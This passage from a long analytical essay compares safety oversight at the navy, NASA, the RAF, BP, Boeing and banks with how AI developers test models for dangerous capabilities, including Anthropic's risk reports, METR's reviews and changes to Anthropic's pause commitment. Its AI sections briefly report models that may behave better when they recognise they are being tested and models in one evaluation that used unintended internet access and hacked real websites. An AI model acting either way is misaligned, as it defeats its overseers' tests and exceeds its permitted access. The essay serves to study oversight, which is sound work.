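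NASA (2002) found that the navy rarely granted waivers and that the programme's requirements were achievable. Waivers are easier to refuse when the requirements can be met. Managers who need an exception for every launch, as NASA's did for the shuttle's booster joints, soon treat exceptions as routine.

Inspectors on each submarine sign off repairs, the squadron audits the submarine, the fleet command audits the squadron, and the navy's engineering command audits the office that manages the SUBSAFE programme. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026) examined these checks on three submarines. In June 2023, squadron auditors had rated the programme aboard USS New Hampshire below standards and listed six deficiencies, two of them urgent. The crew traced the causes and reported what it had done, and the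 squadron confirmed before the submarine sailed that nothing urgent was outstanding. By April 2026, the responsible office had completed 14 of 15 recommendations that the engineering command's auditors made in 2024 and 2025.

The inspector general judged the oversight effective and made no recommendations. The review relied mainly on records and interviews and included only four files on individual repairs, so it is better evidence that the navy follows its procedures than that the hulls are sound.

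According to WHRO (2023), a public broadcaster in Virginia, the navy lost 16 submarines to accidents before Thresher and has lost only one since. That submarine, USS Scorpion, was lost in 1968 and had not been built under SUBSAFE. The programme cannot account for all of the improvement, because many of the earlier losses were small diesel submarines from the first half of the twentieth century, and the nuclear submarines that replaced them differ in almost every respect.

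SUBSAFE has also had lapses. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, describes a mid-1980s review that found complacency after years of success, with people starting to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. The navy did not set up the independent safety and quality office until 1985, 22 years after the loss of Thresher. The navy recovered without losing another submarine because it looked for problems before an accident exposed them.

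The navy's nuclear reactor programme, Naval Reactors, complicates the case for separate safety offices. NASA (2003) reported that the programme had made safety so much a part of ordinary engineering work that it did not need a separate safety office. But its programme managers cannot make critical decisions alone, because all the technical managers concerned must agree. This gives the programme's own engineers a veto that other organisations give to outsiders.

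### NASA's technical authority

NASA had tried independent safety offices before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described one from the early 1960s that depended on the human spaceflight programme for funding and had disappeared from the organisation chart by 1963. NASA built a stronger system after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* (Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, 2004) reports that this system still existed in name by the time of the Columbia accident, but most of its important functions had disappeared or passed to contractors.

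The Columbia board therefore wanted a technical authority with complete control over requirements and waivers, funding directly from headquarters, and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA began by appointing senior engineers, called technical warrant holders, to take charge of the requirements in their fields. "Trusted agents", who also worked on the projects, did much of the warrant holders' analysis.

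NASA asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how this arrangement might fail. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) listed 250 risks. The authority might approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long, or make a good decision that nobody acted on. Blocking safe work and taking too long were dangerous partly because the authority would lose its support as a result.

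The team then simulated NASA's shuttle programme using equations that linked budgets, launch rates, staff skills, complacency and risk. It ran the model 200 times, varying the settings for the technical authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the rest, its credibility rose quickly and then collapsed, and serious accidents became frequent. By the time managers gave safety more money, the warrant holders had lost too much influence to use it well. Overwhelmed staff then issued many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

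Even in the successful runs, the authority weakened slowly. People came to see safety as a solved problem, moved resources to more urgent work and did poorer analysis. Dulac and colleagues concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when a programme seems to be going well.

They also identified a weakness in the design. The warrant holders had their own budgets and managers, but the trusted agents did not and still had to satisfy their projects. In terms of the three-reviewer example, the warrant holder's judgment would share some of the project's errors because both relied on the same people's analysis.

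An earlier version of the model suggested that hiring more contractors had little effect on risk until NASA could no longer supervise them and integrate their work, after which risk rose steeply.

These figures describe the model and are not estimates of NASA's actual odds. The researchers based its equations on inquiry reports, interviews and their own experience of the agency, so a simulated decline partly reflects what they already believed about Columbia. The office of NASA's chief engineer, which ran the technical authority, helped pay for the work. The study is most useful as a list of ways a safeguard can fail while it is still formally in place.

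NASA replaced the warrant holders in 2006 with a simpler system, in which technical authority runs through the engineering managers of its field centres. The new system was tested that June, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had dealt with foam on another part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator and most senior official, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though that is little evidence of who was right. But Griffin had heard the objection from the people responsible for making it, whereas Marshall's managers had kept the argument about Challenger from their superiors.

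The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which opened in 2003, gives engineers a place outside their project to raise a concern. It draws specialists from across the agency, industry and universities, and can run its own tests instead of relying on a project's data. It can improve NASA's estimate of a risk, but it has no veto, so it cannot make managers act on that estimate.

NASA had both safeguards when it accepted the risk of Starliner's overheating thrusters. They may have contributed to the later decision to bring the spacecraft home without its crew, but they did not stop NASA from launching a crew before it had resolved a known fault.

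### New powers in Britain and at BP

Britain's Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, on the recommendation of the Nimrod inquiry. Its head answered to a senior civil servant instead of the chiefs of the armed services. The authority made named senior officers, called duty holders, personally responsible for risks to life in the aircraft under their command. Previously, responsibility for the Nimrod had been divided among so many people that few in senior posts felt it was theirs.

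The new rules had some effect, because poor records were now a reason to stop flying. In April 2014 the RAF grounded nearly 150 cadet training gliders because it could no longer show that they were airworthy. Most stayed on the ground for more than two years, and the ministry later decided not to return many of them to service. Thousands of teenagers missed the chance to fly, and nobody can say how many accidents the decision prevented, if any.

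The authority's effect on accidents is hard to measure because military aircraft crash rarely and the ministry was also retiring old types, including the Nimrod patrol aircraft, which it withdrew the day before the authority opened. The authority remains part of the ministry it regulates, and since 2015 it has belonged to a larger Defence Safety Authority. A future minister who needed savings could weaken it, much as earlier ministers dismantled the RAF's audits.

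BP announced its safety and operational risk division in September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The division placed its own specialists in BP's operating units. These specialists reported through the division to the chief executive, so a local manager with a production target did not control their careers. BP also based bonuses for the last quarter of that year solely on safety.

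BP's count of its most serious leaks, fires and other process-safety events fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. The division probably deserves some of the credit, but BP was also selling refineries and oilfields to pay for the spill. It sold Texas City in early 2013.

In September 2022 a fire killed two workers at the Toledo refinery in Ohio, which BP still operated. The Baker Panel had found low confidence in process safety there 15 years earlier. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, a tower had overfilled and sent liquid into the refinery's fuel-gas system. The two men were draining the liquid when the vapour ignited. Control-room operators had received thousands of alarms in the hours before. An overfilled tower had also caused the Texas City explosion, so BP's central division had not ensured that Toledo could prevent a similar accident.

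### Boeing after the reforms

Boeing reformed while still under heavy commercial pressure, with a grounded fleet, large losses and customers waiting for aircraft. By September 2020, according to BJTonline's *House Report Blasts Boeing, FAA for 737 Max Failures*, it had created a permanent safety committee on its board, set up a new organisation to review product safety, and made engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to programme managers.

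Congress added outside constraints in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS and any changes to them. It restored the FAA's power to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and it set penalties for supervisors who interfered with them. It also required the FAA to convene an expert panel on safety at manufacturers.

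The act let the FAA approve aircraft without a modern crew-alerting system only until the end of 2022, and the two remaining versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline. Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, said the company might cancel the larger one, the MAX 10. Congress lifted the deadline in December 2022. In return, Boeing had to give the MAX a further check on its angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. These were real improvements. Airlines also had a reasonable argument for keeping the cockpits of all their 737s alike, though that similarity had also been Boeing's reason for promising little retraining on the original MAX.

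On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair nearby rivets and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had created the required record of the plug's removal, so no inspector knew to check it.

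The expert panel reported seven weeks later, having done most of its work before the accident. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing's reorganisation had changed whom employees acting for the FAA answered to. This made it harder for managers to retaliate against them, but managers could still do so through pay and the ranking that decided who was laid off first.

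In June 2025 the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and supervision for removing parts during production. It found that the FAA's audits had contributed because they had not made Boeing correct a recurring problem. Only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had opened a door plug before, and he was on holiday when the others opened this one. The NTSB also judged that Boeing's new safety management system was inadequate at the time.

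The door plug accident was a manufacturing failure, whereas the reforms of 2019 and 2020 dealt mostly with design and certification, so those reforms might still have prevented another MCAS. But the accident does count against the broader claim that Boeing had become a different company, because a board committee and a product safety organisation had existed for more than four years and neither had fixed a record-keeping problem in the factory that built Boeing's best-selling aircraft.

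The FAA has since relaxed its controls. Airworthiness certificates confirm that each finished aircraft matches its approved design, and the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began taking turns issuing them. In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing issue them again for all new aircraft of both types. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that this decision followed an eight-month safety review.

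The FAA still has some control over how fast Boeing can grow. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that a new 737 assembly line had passed one regulatory step, but that Boeing must complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from the line and speed up production. By then, the MAX 10 had reached its final certification meeting (Ostrower, *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10*). Higher production will test the reforms more severely than the years when the FAA limited Boeing's output.

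### Risk officers at banks

Banks allow a more systematic test of internal checks, because researchers can compare dozens of them and measure their losses from daily share prices. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large American banking companies from 1995 to 2010. They scored each company's risk management on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
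- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- how his or her pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk, the danger of large losses, as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year. This averaged 4.7% across the sample. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, equivalent to an average fall of about 4.4%. When they compared each bank only with itself in other years, the difference was 13.2%, equivalent to an average fall of about 4.1%. During the financial crisis, in 2007 and 2008, a pre-crisis score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. They warned against applying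 the crisis figure to normal years and noted that it might reflect other differences between the banks.

Cautious banks may choose powerful risk officers, and the officers would then get credit for caution the banks already had. One of Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggests this. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, as they might have if they had learned from their losses.

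The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test of cause and effect. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each size limit with banks just below it. Neither the committees nor the officers reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased it.

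The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether a bank had a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how powerful the officer was. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks had a chief risk officer about 81% of the time, but that officer was among the five highest-paid executives only about 21% of the time. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it can choose someone whom traders ignore.

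Total risk may also be the wrong measure of a bank's risk management. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, likewise found that creating a committee did not reduce risk on average, but argued that a committee can still be valuable. Banks make money by taking risks, and a bank that understands them better may avoid the bad ones and take more of the good ones, so its judgment of risk can improve even if its total risk does not change.

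### Does structure create culture?

Hopkins (2018), in *The use and abuse of culture*, defines culture as "the way we do things around here" and traces it to an organisation's structure. Companies often respond to an accident with a campaign to change employees' attitudes, which he argues gets the order wrong. He later traced Boeing's culture to its structure as well.

Hopkins uses railway punctuality to illustrate how companies create a culture. An inquiry into a crash at Glenbrook in Australia found that a culture of running on time had contributed to it, because the driver was speeding to make up lost minutes. Management had created that culture through its practices rather than through posters. Supervisors questioned drivers who arrived late and could have them fined or suspended, and senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day. Hopkins argues that a company willing to put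 as much effort into safety would get a safety culture in the same way.

A few months before the explosion at Texas City, BP ran workshops there that taught employees to notice early signs of danger. The employees became good at it, but BP had not provided the staff or money to deal with what they reported, so little happened and they grew disillusioned. *Organising for Safety* (Hopkins, 2019) recommends central control of major risks, because decentralised companies let profit and production take precedence over safety.

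The usual reply is that safety structures decay if people stop believing in them. NASA's safety offices decayed twice before the Columbia accident, and the RAF had an independent chief engineer until the ministry abolished the post. SUBSAFE has lasted more than 60 years, supported by a good deal of work to maintain its safety culture. Everyone from new workers to three-star admirals takes annual training and must pass a test. Memorial services each April still include the names of those who died on Thresher, a practice Nancy Leveson of MIT described to WHRO as part of the safety culture.

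Hopkins concedes that an organisation's structure reflects its leaders' priorities, and that those priorities often depend on regulators, shareholders or the public. When asked what a safety specialist could achieve without support at the top, he told Safety Solutions, "It's hopeless, you won't get anywhere." His advice is therefore most useful to leaders who already want to change, or to regulators who can compel them to.

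The disagreement matters less than it seems when designing a safeguard. Changing who controls an engineer's pay is quicker and easier to verify than changing what the engineer believes, so it is sensible to start with structure. The new structure then needs protection from the next round of cuts and from a slow loss of influence that would not show on an organisation chart. In Dulac and colleagues' model, waivers rose too late to warn of this decline. They suggested tracking the number of unresolved safety problems and whether the best engineers still applied to join the technical authority, since employees usually know which jobs their organisation respects.

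## How AI developers judge dangerous capabilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI models. They test new models for dangerous abilities and publish the results in a document that accompanies each model, called a system card or model card. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it makes a case for how much catastrophic risk its Claude models pose.

AI developers work in much the same order as in aviation, from listing dangers to deciding whether to go ahead. But they have nothing as exact as the FAA's table of failure rates, so their staff settle many questions by judgment. A company in a hurry could lean towards release at every step without breaking a rule.

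### From a threat to a test

Staff first choose which threats to examine. In August 2026 Anthropic examined three: models that act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings, models that automate research, and models that help to make biological or chemical weapons. In the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd to leave out cyberattacks, though he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves. For models that act against people's intentions, Anthropic counted only deliberate harm, which excluded damage from careless programming by a model.

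The company then sets a capability threshold for each threat. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*. A narrow definition makes a threshold harder to reach. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's latest threshold for new biological weapons depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He considered this a reasonable main scenario but worried about dangers that arise in other ways.

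Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a terrorist build a weapon, so testers use substitutes such as exam questions about viruses, laboratory problems or programming tasks. Testers may be tempted to choose tasks that a computer can grade quickly, but a model might do badly on those and still greatly help a patient person with a laboratory.

Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, which AI researchers call elicitation. They can give the model better instructions, more computing time, software tools or repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, a tester who runs it once will probably see it fail. Someone who runs it 20 times has a good chance of seeing at least one success:

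1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A criminal can keep trying to misuse a model for months, while every extra week of testing may delay its release. Testers who stop early will get a lower score for dangerous capabilities, which will make the model look safer.

### From a score to a release

Staff next have to infer from the scores how dangerous the model would be in the real world. They can favour release by treating every failed task as evidence of safety and every success as a sign that the task was unrealistic. They can also choose which score to emphasise, and the same model can look like a small step on one test and a large step on another. In August Anthropic described an unreleased model called Model 2. It was only 1.5 points ahead on an index that combines many tests, which Mowshowitz estimated at about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers,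 it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5.

Whether a developer decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on who has the burden of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards against biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A less cautious company could have waited for proof that the safeguards were needed. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon marks its two thresholds for AI research as "not reached", according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting organisation. Such a verdict is much more reassuring if the model failed tests that a dangerous model would have passed than if the tests were inconclusive.

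If a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, the company has to choose them and judge how well they work, and it may overestimate what they cover. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had left its automatic filters for bioweapon content off for a large set of conversations with contractors. According to a security commentator's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the gap lasted 11 months and Anthropic had not noticed it. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and revised its February verdict on that risk. The Nimrod's analysts made a similar mistake when they credited a compartment with a fire-suppression system it did not have.

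Mowshowitz had a related doubt about Anthropic's monitoring. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

The last decision is whether to release the model, and to whom. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use, where it could still influence the company's research and software. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal use as well. If a developer tests thoroughly only before a public launch, it might already have relied on the model for weeks by then.

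Small biases in individual choices compound. Suppose a company handles a dangerous model safely only if it makes all eight of these choices well, and it makes each one well 95% of the time. It then handles about 66% (0.95⁸) of dangerous models safely. If pressure lowers the rate for each choice to 90%, the company handles about 43% safely, although someone who examined any single choice would see little wrong with it.

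### Differences from aircraft and refineries

AI developers usually describe catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers because they have almost no data on failure rates. No model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind they are trying to prevent, and a model has no separate parts with known failure rates, whereas Boeing's engineers could look up how often angle-of-attack sensors had failed. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of models acting against people's intentions from "very low" to "low", ai.rud.is reported. It is hard to say what evidence would prove either rating wrong.

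An airliner also keeps roughly the same design for decades, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months, and users can make an existing model more capable by giving it new tools. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, began its official review of Anthropic's February risk report on 6 March 2026 and sent the company the result on 27 April. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but by then METR had already tested a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in March.

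Unlike a pressure gauge, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In the limitations of its August analysis, Anthropic says that this may be more common than it believes. It argued that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests, but Mowshowitz replied that the tests would be undermined much more if a model really were dangerous.

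An invented example shows why he may be right. Suppose that 1 in 100 models is dangerous, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, about 1 in 1,000 of the models that pass is dangerous. But if dangerous models usually recognise the tests and behave well, so that the tests catch only 10%, about 1 in 110 of the models that pass is dangerous, which is barely lower than the rate before testing.

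AI developers have an advantage over NASA's contractors because they can run the exact product thousands of times, often cheaply and without hurting anyone. Nobody had tested a full booster joint at the temperature forecast for Challenger's launch. But repeating tests is less useful when they are too easy.

### Tests that models outgrow

METR measures how long a task a model can complete. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

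P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. A three-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person three hours, however long the model itself takes.

Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists METR's estimates for several generations of models:

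| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. If a model solved three of five such tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

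METR called measurements above 16 hours unstable and stopped giving precise estimates in that range. It thought its tasks could still show that a model was much more capable than the best ones then known, but not how much more capable. In November 2026 it was still struggling to keep up. METR's latest update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

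Longer tasks would help, but the human completion times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the differences between the people who did the tasks, would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how capable any one model is, but most capability thresholds depend on how capable a particular model is.

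When a model gets nearly everything on a test right, testers say it has saturated the test. A saturated test cannot rule out a dangerous ability, so the developer has to build harder tests or rely on softer evidence, such as the opinions of its staff.

### Sixteen employees and a survey

Anthropic relied on its staff's opinions in February 2026, when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. The fear behind this threat is that AI could speed up dangerous science, including the development of more powerful AI, faster than people could control it. Anthropic's argument had three parts:

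- Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, because it could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company.
- AI research was a good early indicator for other kinds of research, and the one Anthropic understood best.
- A model that could not fully automate AI research therefore posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the first claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

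METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees gave little evidence about the risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 49%. Even if all 16 had ticked it, Anthropic could not have concluded that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

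Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. The larger problem is that Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers. If six employees misread a question, and three give answers that are too alarming while three give answers that are too reassuring, a company that checks only the alarming answers will leave the reassuring mistakes uncorrected. NASA's engineers had also looked for reasons to doubt their results when Crater predicted severe damage to Columbia.

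One of the five participants never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic still wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Employees read in the introduction that the survey would be one of the main inputs for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these problems minor and was more concerned that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work. In its early-2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed that AI was making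 them faster (METR, 2026).

METR also disputed the reasoning based on the survey. It argued that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example if models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction. It also said Anthropic had not explained why automated AI research would become dangerous before automated research in biology or cybersecurity, though METR thought this likely.

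METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown that it was, and the best evidence for it came after the release.

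### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, ai.rud.is noted, Anthropic still called the risk from automated research low, but with less confidence because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Its policy now also had a threshold for the pace of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than more computing power or other resources.

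In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, which METR read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

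The public wording may have been true, but it placed the company on one side of a threshold when the company's own estimate was too imprecise to reliably show which side it was on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

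On the same day METR published its own estimate of the speed-up, after eleven weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this, which also appear in Brinsa's account except for the comparison with other developers:

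| METR's analysis | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of many tests, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same index under other assumptions | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times | |
| Judgment based on all the evidence | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

The choice of models also affects the estimated speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that one of Anthropic's system cards had put it at about 1.7, and that including more of the company's unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.) Someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

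METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Readers cannot check most of METR's reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers speed up.

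Anthropic's staff thought AI had made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to informal polls in which they voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A speed-up of that size need not contradict an overall doubling, however. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, pointed out that computing power also drives progress, so the researchers' own contribution has to grow two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If experiments need labour and computing power in equal measure, so that

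progress in research = √(labour × computing power)

then a threefold increase with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. On these assumptions researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra thought the true figure might be nearer ten, because easy discoveries run out faster when research speeds up.

Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That is a reasonable reading, but METR compared recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during the period METR used, the comparison would exaggerate the acceleration.

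Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because either observing or expecting a doubling is enough. Relying on expectations also meant that Anthropic did not concede that its August statement had been wrong.

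In both risk reports, Anthropic claimed more than its evidence supported. In February it inferred a very low risk from a survey that could not distinguish a very low probability from a moderate one. In August its public answer was firmer than its private estimate justified. Neither case shows a commercial motive. Anthropic's staff may have believed what they wrote, and METR agreed both times that catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic also gave METR the documents that revealed the difference between its public and private wording.

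It is also unclear which answer would have been better for the business. Admitting that the threshold had been crossed might have led to costly safeguards or attention from regulators, but faster progress also appeals to prospective shareholders. METR's published work on Anthropic's risk reports contains nothing comparable to Boeing's 2013 minutes, which linked the company's description of MCAS to the cost of training.

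## Warning signs that can be checked at AI developers

People outside an AI company can rarely check its estimate of a catastrophic risk, but they can more easily check whether it is doing things that NASA, Boeing, BP and the Ministry of Defence did before their disasters. Many organisations do some of these things and never have a disaster, so a warning sign is a reason to ask the company for an explanation, not proof that its risk analysis is bad.

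| Sign | Where it appeared | What to look for at an AI developer | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who object must prove danger | Challenger, Columbia | Releases that go ahead when tests are inconclusive | The evidence of danger is weak, and some objectors would never be satisfied |
| Managers rewrite limits as they come near | Challenger's repeated waivers | A changed capability threshold shortly before a model might cross it | The old limit was badly worded |
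| Staff cite past releases as evidence of safety | Challenger, Nimrod | Risk reports that rely on months of use without a catastrophe | Heavy use is good evidence about common, visible harms |
| Testing time shrinks | The shuttle's software, where managers proposed fewer tests | The number of days between testers receiving a model and its release | Automated tests are faster |
| Technical posts disappear | Nimrod | Closed safety teams, and whether anyone inherited their power to object | The same people do the same work elsewhere in the company |
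| Product measures outweigh experts' unease | Texas City, where the injury rate looked good | Releases that testers doubted but users liked | Experts' hunches are often wrong |
| Internal and public estimates differ | 737 MAX, where Boeing had no record of telling the FAA about the ten-second test | Private reports that are less confident than public ones | The missing evidence is a trade secret |

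Anthropic's two estimates of its research speed-up in August 2026 are an example of the last sign. Several of the other signs also appear in the public record.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that an Anthropic researcher quoted this passage to a critic as proof that the conditions for a pause were clear.

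Anthropic loosened the promise in stages. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, traces an exception that at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of the capability thresholds without equivalent protection. In February 2026, in version 3.0, it dropped the promise to pause. The wider exception made that last step smaller than it would have been in 2023, just as each longer greasing interval at Alaska Airlines made the next one look modest.

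Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.
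- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable intelligence agencies.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

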